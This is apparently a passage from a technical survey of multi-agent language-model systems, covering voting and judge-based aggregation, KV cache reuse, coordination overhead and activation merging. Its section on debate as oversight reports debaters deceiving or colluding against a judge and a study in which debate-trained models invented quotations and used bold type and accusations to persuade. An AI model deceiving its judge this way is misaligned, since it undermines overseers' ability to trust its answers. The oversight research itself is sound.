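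Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, compared vote shares with accuracy on five benchmarks, with agents either answering alone or communicating in a debate, a chain, a star or a tree. When agents answered GSM8K questions alone, the vote share was lower than the accuracy, because the agents that were wrong gave many different numbers. An answer with 40% of the votes can then be far ahead of any rival. When agents communicated in a chain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the vote share was higher than the accuracy, because the agents converged on wrong answers.

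Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the vote share was off by an average of 18.0 points. Fitting a simple correction curve reduced the error to 8.2 points, but the curve gives every 80% majority the same confidence, whether the agents reached it independently or by copying. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore compare each group with a run in which the same agents answered without communicating. The first round of an all-to-all debate already provides this comparison, because every agent answers alone. Saving those answers lets a program check whether a large majority existed before the agents read one another's answers or formed only afterwards.

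## How is one answer chosen when many debaters disagree?

When debaters still disagree at the end of a debate, there are four common ways to choose one answer. The first is the majority vote from the earlier sections, more precisely a *plurality vote*, since the most common answer wins even with less than half of the votes. The second is a *confidence-weighted vote*, in which a vote counts for more when the agent is more confident in its answer. The other two use a *judge*, one more model call that reads the debaters' answers (the *candidates*) and either picks one or writes a new answer.

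The debaters decided together in 52.3% of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, and a judge decided in 39.1%. Only 4.0% combined the two, usually by calling a judge when the group failed to agree. The table compares the four ways of choosing an answer, again with a 200-token question and 500-token answers. Its figures are based on a judge who reads only the final answers.

| Method | Two debaters who disagree | Many debaters | Tokens read to decide, with 2, 10 and 50 debaters |
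|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | Always a tie | Fewer ties, but votes can split | None |
| Confidence-weighted vote | The more confident agent wins | A few overconfident agents can outvote the rest | None |
| Judge picks a candidate | Two possible orders to check | A candidate's place in a long list can decide its chances | 1,200, 5,200 and 25,200 |
| Judge writes a new answer | Blends two answers | Blends many, and may lose the best one | 1,200, 5,200 and 25,200 |

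### Ties and split votes

Papers often recommend an odd number of agents, which rules out ties when a question has two options but not when it has more. In the earlier example of five agents choosing among one right and three wrong answers, two answers tie for first place about 32% of the time.

A program can break a tie with a coin toss, another round or a judge. Tillmann describes a study in which a judge settled such deadlocks better than a majority vote did. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) used another round. It kept the debate among three Llama 3 agents the same and changed only the decision rule. Under approval voting, where an agent may vote for as many answers as it likes, 59% of debates ended without a decision because the agents tended to approve every answer and so tied repeatedly.

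One study's main result is that voting beats consensus, in which agents talk until enough of them agree, by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks. Two thirds of that advantage comes from one set of murder mysteries, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% with voting and 28.4% with consensus. The small model had trouble following the prompt in the consensus debates, and the 70-billion-parameter model did not show the gap. *L-MAD* (2026), a test on legal reasoning, also found that the best rule depends on the model. Voting was better for models of about 8 billion parameters, while consensus was generally better from 30 billion upwards.

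With more than two agents, votes can also split among similar answers. In the concert problem, where the right answer is 40, suppose five of eleven agents answer 40, four answer 38 and two answer 38.4. The right answer wins, although six agents made the same mistake of subtracting 20%. If a ranked vote transferred the two votes for 38.4 to those agents' second choice, presumably 38, the wrong answer would win six to five.

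The right answer can lose a vote when agents write it in different ways. If three agents write "40", two write "40 people" and four write "38", a program that compares exact text picks 38, even though five agents answered 40. The program therefore has to group equivalent answers before counting them, which gets harder as agents produce more variants.

### Weights that reflect confidence

Adding up the agents' stated confidence is the obvious way to weight a vote, but it gives too little credit to a very confident agent. Take the earlier case of one agent that is 95% sure of its answer and four that are each 60% sure of another. The sums are 0.95 and 2.40, so the four win. For independent agents with accurate confidence c and a question with two options, the correct weight is

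ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

With these weights, the lone agent wins by 2.94 to 1.62, as it should. But the formula also gives overconfident agents too much weight. An agent that wrongly claims to be 99% sure gets a weight of 4.60, enough to outvote eleven agents that are each 60% sure.

Models tend to be overconfident. Tillmann reports that the debate method ReConcile was tested with an unweighted vote, a vote weighted by stated confidence, and a vote weighted by confidence adjusted downwards. The adjusted version was best, but only slightly. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) proposed two rules that also account for the models' skill and the correlation between their answers. Both did better than standard baselines on benchmarks including MMLU.

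### A judge that picks a candidate

Unlike a vote, a judge can consider the reasoning behind each answer, so it can choose a right answer that only one agent gave. However, the judge's prompt grows with the debate. If the judge reads every answer from all R rounds, its prompt has p + Rnm tokens. With five rounds, that is 5,200 tokens for two agents and 125,200 for fifty, which nearly fills a 128,000-token context window.

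Tillmann describes a derivation in which the judge's context grows with the square of the number of agents when all agents read each other's answers and the judge receives every agent's full chat history. These histories overlap because each one includes the answers that the agent read. After one revision round, the histories of ten agents total 57,000 tokens, while one copy of the question and all twenty answers takes 10,200.

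A judge also has to compare more candidate answers. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026), language models answered questions with 5 to 160 options, exactly one of them right, and their accuracy fell steadily as the options increased. Longer prompts explained only part of the drop. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text instead of more options hardly lowered accuracy on a question-answering task, and lowered it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on average on medical diagnosis. With more options, the models' scores for the right option dropped sharply, while their scores for the wrong ones stayed fairly stable.

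As the list grew, the models also came to favour options near its start, and a right answer placed late became harder to find. With 160 options, accuracy rose by about 20 points when the model chose within small groups and then among the winners, and by about as much when its choices over several shuffled orders were combined. These options were not debaters' answers. In a real debate many agents give the same answer, so a program could show the judge one candidate for each distinct answer and keep the list short.

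Position also matters with only two candidates, but not always in the same direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges by swapping the order of two candidates. In cases where the swap changed a judge's verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever candidate came second 87% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 83%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was far less sensitive to order, 48%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score answers against a rubric and found that a change of order that should not matter gave a different top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts.

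With two candidates, running the judge once in each order shows whether order affects its choice. Ten candidates have about 3.6 million possible orders, which is too many to run. Instead, the judge can run ten times, with the first candidate moved to the end of the list after each run, so that every candidate appears in every position once. For the ten agents in the table, this takes 52,000 input tokens, as many as a whole round of all-to-all debate.

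### A judge that writes a new answer

Only a judge that writes its own answer can be right when every debater is wrong. It can also combine the good parts of several essays. But it can mix a good answer with bad ones, and no debater has checked the result.

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) tested these methods on 42 tasks, using a team of different models. A panel of judges compared each of the team's answers with that of a single strong model. The team's estimated win rate was 81.0% when a judge picked a candidate, 49.6% with a majority vote and 17.9% when a model blended the candidates. Some of the advantage of picking is circular, because judges that graded the answers had also helped to select them. With fully independent judges, the win rates shrank by 53% to 67%, but the direction of the findings held. Earlier work on blending, known as Mixture-of-Agents,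 reported gains over any single model, so the 17.9% result may not apply to blending in general.

The paper also gives a simple model of when a varied team pays off. Let M be the average quality of the team's candidates, O the average quality of its best candidate, and B the quality of the strongest single model. A judge's skill s is 0 if it picks no better than chance and 1 if it always finds the best candidate. The team beats the single model only if

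s > (B − M) ÷ (O − M)

With B = 70, M = 60 and O = 80, the judge's skill s must be above 0.5. Adding a debater that is weaker than average may raise O but lowers M, so a larger team is worthwhile only if the judge is good enough. At s = 0, the best team is the strongest model alone.

A model that solves problems well doesn't necessarily combine answers well. In *A Scalable Multi-LLM Collaboration System with Retrieval-based Selection and Exploration-Exploitation-Driven Enhancement* (2025), Qwen3-32B outscored Llama-3.3-70B by 8 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but Llama was 4 points better when each combined other models' answers. Training may help. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to find the correct solution when only a minority of answers contain it.

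### When a judge reuses the candidates' caches

Each debater has already computed a KV cache for its own answer, so a judge could load those caches instead of processing all the answers again. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the judge's choices. For each question, four agents wrote candidate answers, and the judge named the best one and gave a final answer. The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B in every role.

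The researchers gave the judge the same candidate texts in several ways. In ordinary prefill, the judge processed the whole prompt from the start. In naive reuse, a program shifted each candidate's cache to its new position and joined the four caches end to end. KVCOMM adds a correction to each cache, estimated from stored examples, and falls back on ordinary processing when no example is close enough.

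Their main measure is the Judge Consistency Rate:

JCR = 100 × (questions on which the judge picks the same candidate with reuse as with ordinary prefill) ÷ (all questions)

Both runs show the candidates in the same order. A judge picking at random from the four candidates would score about 25%. The table gives accuracy and JCR, in percent, for candidates that the agents wrote in turn, each agent reading the earlier candidates first. HumanEval is a set of programming tasks.

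| Task and order of candidates | Ordinary prefill, accuracy | Naive reuse, accuracy | Naive reuse, JCR | KVCOMM, accuracy | KVCOMM, JCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, as written | 45.1 | 49.0 | 31.4 | 39.2 | 66.7 |
| MMLU, shuffled | 44.4 | 39.9 | 27.5 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| GSM8K, as written | 71.3 | 11.8 | 50.9 | 64.1 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K, shuffled | 70.5 | 17.0 | 19.9 | 63.8 | 51.8 |
| HumanEval, as written | 33.5 | 46.0 | 64.6 | 51.6 | 57.1 |
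| HumanEval, shuffled | 31.7 | 49.1 | 23.6 | 49.7 | 21.7 |

On MMLU, naive reuse changed accuracy by only about four points, which is within the noise, yet the judge picked a different candidate on more than two thirds of the questions. KVCOMM's accuracy on GSM8K was the same in both orders, but shuffling cut its JCR from 87.9% to 51.8%. Accuracy can hide such changes because several candidates often share an answer, and because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Reuse can also change accuracy, however. Naive reuse sharply lowered it on GSM8K, and reuse raised it on HumanEval.

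The likely cause is that reused caches lack the comparison between candidates. In ordinary prefill, the tokens of candidate 3 attend to candidates 1 and 2, so their keys and values already reflect the differences. A cache from the agent that wrote candidate 3 reflects what that agent had read. Liang and colleagues found that, as the judge produced its first token, cache reuse barely changed its attention to the first candidate but made its attention to later candidates weaker and more erratic.

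They then used ordinary prefill but blocked each candidate's tokens from attending to earlier candidates. Accuracy on MMLU changed by less than two points in three of four settings and fell by 6.5 points in the fourth, while JCR dropped to between 22% and 32%, close to chance. This is strong evidence that the judge's choice depends on attention between candidates. That dependence also fits the effect of shuffling. When agents wrote in sequence and the judge read in the same order, each cache already reflected the earlier candidates, and shuffling made that information wrong.

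Adding candidates often raised accuracy but lowered JCR for every reuse method. Part of the fall is built in, since chance agreement is 50% with two candidates and 10% with ten. A two-candidate test would therefore make reuse look safer than it is. JCR also treats the ordinary judge as the standard, and that judge may be wrong. A changed choice matters most when something depends on which agent won, such as a training reward or an explanation to a user. (A later section covers the wider problem of merging caches in one receiver.)

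### Debate as a means of oversight

In the 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, which differs from all-to-all debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers. A human or a weaker model judges the debate and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the original experiments, in which debaters helped a limited judge classify an image by revealing information about it.

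The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater that lies should expect its opponent to expose it, because the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side gains whatever the other loses. Honest argument is then the best strategy for both.

### Why a third debater changes the incentives

The argument does not apply unchanged to three or more debaters, even if only one can win. The explanation below is based on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements.

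Refuting a rival takes words that a debater could have used to support its own case. The refuter gets the whole benefit when there are only two debaters, but shares it with the other rivals when there are more. For example, a refutation might take away a liar's entire 60% chance of winning and split it equally among the remaining debaters, while the effort lowers the refuter's own chance by 10 points.

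- With two debaters, the refuter gains 60 points and pays 10.
- With three, the refuter gains 30 and pays 10, while the third debater gains 30 and pays nothing.
- With seven, the refuter gains 10 and pays 10, so it has no reason to bother.

Between those extremes, each rival does better if another refutes the lie. If each refutes with the probability that makes refuting and waiting equally good for it, the lie goes unanswered 11% of the time with three debaters, 35% with four and 80% with six. These figures depend on the assumptions, and they would be lower if the judge gave the refuter extra credit.

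Two debaters may also gain by siding against a third. If an honest debater has a 50% chance of winning and two others have 25% each, those two can attack the leader and spare each other. If the leader's chance then falls to 20%, theirs rise to 40% each. They need no secret agreement, because attacking the leader is in each one's interest. This helps the judge when the leader is lying but misleads it when the leader is honest. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that even two debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but under strict zero-sum scoring they can't both gain by doing so.

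One option is a knockout tournament of two-debater contests. With fifty candidates, this takes 49 debates, and the winner has to get through up to six. If the judge were right 80% of the time, the right answer would survive six debates only about 26% of the time. Letting every pair debate would tolerate more judging errors but take 1,225 debates.

### Oversight experiments in 2025 and 2026

Experiments have used only two debaters. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) assigns opposing answers to two expert models that work with images and text, and a weaker model judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* also uses two debaters and one judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models resolve their disagreement step by step. The step-by-step format helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but was slightly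 worse for stronger judges.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains models in two roles, Alice and Bob, with a model as judge. Extra turns helped more when the judge was weaker. Even with two debaters, the training rewarded whatever persuaded the judge, so it also taught bad habits. Bob often invented quotations instead of criticising the mathematics, and Alice used bold type, capitals and accusations in her final turn.

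A brief search found no oversight experiment with three or more debaters, although one recent paper cites a variant with multiple agents. That paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), keeps two debaters and adds judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technical topics. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

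Single human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% after. When Carro and colleagues combined the human judges' verdicts by vote, accuracy was 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Panels of language models gained little. With copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as judges, a vote among three was right 53.8% of the time and a vote among seven 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

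Conformity became a problem again when the model judges discussed the case. In seven-judge panels made up of copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

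## When does dividing a task among agents cost more than it returns?

In a debate, every agent works on the whole question. Agents can also split a task, each doing one part with tools such as web search, a file editor or a command line. The group then has to decide who does what, pass on partial results and keep track of changes. *Coordination overhead* is the extra turns, tokens or time a group uses compared with one agent on the same task.

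In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of agent group on six benchmarks of this sort. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

### One agent against four kinds of group

The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five designs:

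- A single agent works through the task step by step.
- In an independent group, three agents work without contact, and a program joins their outputs end to end. There is no vote.
- In a debate group, three agents hold an all-to-all debate.
- In a central group, an extra agent called the orchestrator splits the task among three workers, checks their results and combines them.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator too, but its workers can also message each other.

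A configuration is one model in one design on one benchmark. Four benchmarks with nine models and two with eight make 260 configurations, but the averages for the last two are consistent with nine models each, so the true number may be 270. Every design had the same prompts and tools. The table shows the average success rate in percent, and figures marked "about" come from rounded percentage changes.

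| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9 | 63.1 (central) | About 55 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many websites | 31.8 | 34.7 (debate) | About 21 (independent) |
| Workbench | Office work such as e-mail and calendars | 62.9 | 66.4 (debate) | About 56 (independent) |
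| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a command line | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (central) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

The paper's headline figures, +80.8% on financial analysis and −70.0% on planning, are relative changes, equivalent to a gain of 28 points and a loss of 40. The average change across all benchmarks and group designs was −0.3%.

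Judging from the agents' logs, the two extremes seem to differ in how much useful work there is to divide. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into place and crafts the wall, which takes three turns. A centrally coordinated group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, without waiting for one another.

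Even there, most of the gain did not need communication. The independent group gained about 20 points without its agents exchanging any messages, while the central group gained 28. Communication among agents or with an orchestrator therefore accounts for at most the remaining eight points.

Groups of agents had little to gain on the two coding benchmarks. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, likewise reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

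### Was the compute really matched?

Kim and colleagues aimed to give every design the same budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task on average. But they report that a single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens as a central group and 5.0 times as many as a hybrid group. All three succeeded about equally often, so the groups must have used roughly three and five times as many tokens as the single agent. The matched budget may count only the agents' reasoning, not the messages they read.

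If the groups had more tokens, their loss on planning is a stronger result. Their gain on financial analysis is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from the additional tokens.

### How many more turns does a group take?

The overhead figures of 58% to 515% measure extra turns, where a turn is one step of reasoning followed by a response. The last column of the table shows each design's average failure rate divided by the single agent's.

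| Design | Turns per task | Overhead | Success rate (%) | Error amplification in the logs | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 46.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Debate | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Central | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Some of this overhead probably comes from the settings. Three debaters taking three steps in each of three rounds would use 27 turns, and debate groups averaged 26.1 turns.

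The researchers also fitted a curve for the number of turns T that a group of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, doubling the size of a large group multiplies its turns by about 3.3. Six agents would take 69 turns and ten would take 157.

Those two numbers are extrapolations. The main experiments used three workers, with an orchestrator as a fourth agent in two of the designs. Three agents took 11.4 turns in an independent group and 26.1 in a debate, so the design matters at least as much as the size. Going from one agent to three also meant going from no rounds to several, so the curve combines the effects of rounds and size. In a debate with a fixed number of rounds, turns grow in proportion to the group's size, and only the reading grows with its square.

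### What "17.2 times" means

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized groups 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because the single agent already failed 53% of its tasks, so independent groups could not have failed 17 times as many.

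The researchers estimate that the failure rate itself was amplified by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give smaller factors, from 0.98 for debate to 1.18 for independent groups. On a separate measure, independent groups made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while groups that checked their work made 22.7% fewer on average.

The ranking of the designs is still plausible. An orchestrator reads every worker's result before using it in the answer, and the independent design has no such check. Leaving out something already established accounted for 15.8% to 25.2% of errors with one agent, but only 8.3% with an orchestrator. Checking also introduces errors, though. Misread messages and conflicts over who does what accounted for 1.8% of errors in centralized groups and 12.4% in hybrid groups, which have the most complicated rules.

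The result also says little against majority voting, because the independent groups joined their outputs without comparing them.

### How firm is the 45% threshold?

The study's best-known advice is that groups stop being worthwhile once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold comes from a 20-parameter equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and measures such as overhead.

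The equation predicts only moderately well. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained 37% of the variation in success rates (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A four-parameter version using only ability, tools and number of agents explained 36%. The full equation also has the worst AIC of the four versions compared, although the paper says it has the best. AIC is a score that penalises extra parameters, and lower is better, but the full equation's −236.3 is the highest of the four.

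The coefficient for the number of agents is 0.040, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so adding agents could help slightly, hurt slightly or make no difference. This is weak evidence that the number of agents doesn't matter, because the runs used to fit the equation had at most four agents, and that number varied little independently of the system's design.

The threshold depends on that same coefficient. In the equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

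0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the study's average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which the researchers convert to about 45%. If the first number took any value in its interval and the second were exact, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. And whenever the first number is close to zero, the crossing point falls near the average single-agent score, which here was 46.6%. A set of easier benchmarks could well have produced a higher threshold.

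The second number, −0.236, is significant on an ordinary test (p = 0.004), but not after the researchers correct for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105) or for testing 19 coefficients at once (p = 0.084). They call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the term that remains significant after both corrections is the single agent's score by itself. That term shows that success rates are higher where single agents do well, which is a different claim from the saturation effect.

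The scores of individual models give more direct support. In the eight cases where a single agent scored above 45% on the two coding benchmarks, groups won one of 32 comparisons. Where the single agent scored below 45%, groups won 23 of 36. Chance exaggerates this contrast because each score comes from 20 tasks and has a standard error of about 11 points. Some single agents with high scores were partly lucky, so a group of the same model would look worse even if it were equally good.

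A group can outperform a single agent that already scores well. On Workbench, the single agent solved 62.9% of the tasks and the debate group still did better. The 45% threshold is safer to read as a rough sign that a group has little room to improve than as a limit that applies to other tasks.

The equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the left-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues then tested it on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The equation predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three, but that design was best for none.

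### Groups of up to nine agents

In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested groups of one, three, five, seven and nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and fell at nine. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate groups peaked at a smaller size, and central groups gained little beyond five agents.

These results conflict with the paper's claim of a hard ceiling beyond three or four agents. They fit a milder conclusion, that the best group size depends on the model and the design. The study has no accuracy results for groups larger than nine, and those for groups of five to nine come from only two models, both from one company.

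Combining stronger and weaker models did not remove the limit. Seven centralized groups that did so averaged 12.6 points lower accuracy than groups using the stronger model in every role. Six mixed debate groups averaged 2.0 points higher than debate groups using only the stronger model.

### Up to 32 agents building web applications

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested systems of 1 to 32 agents, all using the same model from the Kimi family. The agents acted as product manager, architect, engineers and project manager, and built eight small applications, such as an online shop and a library system.

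Total token use rose with every increase in group size. Tokens per agent fell at first, reached a minimum at about eight agents (six for a ticket-booking system) and then rose again. The researchers call the group size at this minimum the optimal population.

A simple formula for token use produces the same shape. Suppose a project uses a fixed 64,000 tokens, plus 10,000 for each agent, plus 1,000 times the square of the number of agents for coordination. These numbers are made up for illustration.

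| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 8 | 208,000 | 26,000 |
| 32 | 1,408,000 | 44,000 |

Eight agents have the lowest average, but they use 2.8 times as many tokens as one agent to build the same application. They are the better choice only if they build a better application or finish sooner, and the study did not report quality or running time at each group size. The low average therefore doesn't show that eight is the best number of agents.

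The same paper proposes a design with a coordinator and specialised workers, and compares it with two other systems on five applications. The design completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an earlier multi-agent system, but used four times as many tokens. In the comparison with Claude Code, a coding agent, the design completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the design took 214.5 seconds and Claude Code took 159.7.

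The 3.7-point lead over Claude Code is too small to rely on, because the design's score on the equipment-borrowing application varied far more than that between runs, from 78% in the first comparison to 100% in the second. The token counts also probably contain a mistake. For one application, both systems are listed with 1,174 tokens and more than 850 lines of working code, which is far too few tokens for that much code.

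### Coordination in networks of up to 100 agents

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) studied problems that consist entirely of coordination. Each agent can message only its neighbours in a network. After a fixed number of rounds, every agent gives its own answer, and the answers must be compatible. In one task the agents must choose a single leader, and in another they must all name the same value, 0 or 1. The other tasks require neighbours to join different teams, agents to form pairs, and the group to pick coordinators so that every link has a coordinator at one or both ends.

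The main tests used ten models in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 80% of the problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 26%. Success rates generally fell as networks grew. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 48% in the main tests, also ran in networks of 20 to 100 agents. Its success rate fell steadily to nearly zero at 100 agents.

The scores may have fallen more steeply than each agent's performance did, because a single wrong agent fails the whole network. If each agent independently made the right choice 97% of the time, a network of 4 would succeed 89% of the time, a network of 16 about 61%, and a network of 100 only 5%. With partial credit on the team task, Gemini 2.0 Flash put 86% of neighbouring pairs in different teams, although it solved only 32% of the networks completely. However, agents that choose at random can score above 50% with partial credit.

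AgentsNet has no single-agent comparison. One agent that saw the whole network could assign the teams itself, so the experiment measures how well agents coordinate but can't show when dividing a task is worthwhile. The results at 100 agents also come from one model that was already behind the best ones in 2025, and stronger models may handle larger networks.

### Where a group loses time and tokens

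**Waiting.** An agent often can't start until another has finished. If a share s of the work has to happen in order and n agents divide the rest evenly, the group is at most

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one agent. This is Amdahl's law, from parallel computing. With s = 0.3, ten agents are 2.7 times as fast, and no number of agents can be more than 3.3 times as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams whose members get their parts in advance generally follow classic scaling laws of this kind. Teams that organise themselves have further problems, including conflicting changes, the cost of messages and stragglers, which are slow members that hold up the rest.

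Kim and colleagues report redundancy of 0.41 to 0.50 in their groups of agents. They define redundancy in one place as the share of subtasks that several agents performed and in another as the similarity of the agents' outputs, so the exact figure is hard to interpret. Some duplication is useful, because an agent that repeats a calculation can find a mistake in it. Duplication didn't help in this way in the PlanCraft example, because the agents were looking up facts that they could all already see.

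When several agents act at once, each one's information can go out of date, and their views of the task can diverge. In one AgentsNet problem, two neighbouring agents, Kyle and Dorothy, told each other in the second round that they planned to pair with someone else. Both plans fell through, but neither wrote to the other again. At the end, each reported that no partner was available, although they could have paired with each other.

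Agents can also accept wrong information. In a fully connected network of four agents, one announced in the last round that the network was a star with itself at the centre. Two of the other three believed it and dropped a plan that would have worked. Several agents that see the same conflict may also all switch to the same new team and collide again, just as debaters who revise at the same time can swap answers. Extra agents sometimes repair such errors. In another run, an agent noticed that two of its neighbours had chosen the same team and warned them both.

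**Context split among agents.** A single agent has everything it has read and done in one context. Members of a group each have part of it, and have to spend tokens telling the others what they know. Suppose a group has 4,800 tokens in all, each agent needs 400 to take in the task, and each message that one agent sends another costs 100. If every agent sends one message to every other agent, the tokens left for the work itself are

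4,800 − 400n − 100n(n − 1)

One agent has 4,400 tokens left, three agents have 1,000 each, and five have 160 each. Three agents can still do well if the task splits into three separate pieces of 1,000 tokens, as some financial questions roughly do. If the task needs one unbroken 2,000-token chain of reasoning, as planning may, only the single agent can finish it.

Agents incur this overhead because they share what they know as text. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents could avoid some of it by sharing activations directly, and that the overhead might then grow differently as their number increases.

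## What happens when several models' activations are combined in one receiver?

A receiver can read several text messages one after another, but it needs a rule, called a *merge*, to combine several senders' activations. Most of these rules come from experiments with one sender, and they behave differently as senders are added.

### Adding, averaging and replacing single vectors

Ramesh and Li combined one sender's vector with the receiver's by replacement, sum or mean. With n senders, each with one vector, there would be n vectors to combine with the receiver's.

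If n models each send a vector, replacing the receiver's activation with one of them discards the other n − 1. A program could instead give each vector its own position in the receiver's input, as HyLaT does, but the order of the senders may then matter because the receiver processes the vectors as a sequence.

A sum keeps something from every sender, but it can be much longer than the vectors that the receiver's later layers normally handle. Suppose the senders' vectors and the receiver's own all have the same length, and every pair has cosine similarity c, which is 0 for unrelated vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way. The sum's length, as a multiple of the usual length, is then

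√((n + 1)(1 + nc))

If a receiver's activation and those of n senders all have the same norm, their sum has about √(n + 1) times that norm when the vectors are unrelated and n + 1 times when they are aligned. The mean is the sum divided by n + 1, so each sender has a weight of only 1/(n + 1).

| Senders | Length of sum, unrelated | Length of sum, c = 0.5 | Length of sum, aligned | Length of mean, unrelated | Angle between the merged vector and one sender's, unrelated |
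|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 9 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 10 | 0.32 | 72° |
| 49 | 7.1 | 35.7 | 50 | 0.14 | 82° |

The sum and the mean of the senders' activations differ only in length, so both make the same angle with any sender's activations. With 49 unrelated senders, the merged vector is almost at right angles to each sender's activations, and little of each message is left.

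The vector's length matters because each layer in most current models rescales the vector before reading it, then adds an update to the unscaled original. If the vector is five times too long, an update of the usual size changes its direction much less than it should. If the vector is too short, later updates soon outweigh the message.

All of this is arithmetic, and Ramesh and Li tested only one sender. In their experiment, summing the sender's and receiver's activations worked about as badly as averaging them, and both did far worse than replacing the receiver's activation with the sender's. The sum is twice as long as the mean, so the similar scores suggest that blending the two vectors did more harm than the wrong length. The experiment doesn't show how much length would matter with ten senders.

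A sum or mean also behaves somewhat like a majority vote. If four senders' vectors lean towards the same wrong answer and a fifth leans towards the right one, the merged vector leans towards the wrong one. Unlike a vote, the merge leaves no tally that a program could check for disagreement.

### Averaging two whole caches

Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, applies a weighted average to entire KV caches. The method, CacheFuse, needs no training.

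1. The sender and the receiver each process the same prompt and build their own caches.
2. At every layer and token position, a program computes θ × (sender's keys and values) + (1 − θ) × (receiver's keys and values).
3. The receiver writes its answer from the result.

At θ = 0 the receiver uses only its own cache, at θ = 1 only the sender's, and at θ = 0.5 the mean of the two. The caches must have the same shape, as they do for Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B and for Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows percent accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions.

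| Sender → receiver | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Plain mean | Best θ | Sender's cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B → 4B | 78.0 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 86.6 (θ = 0.5) | 71.4 |
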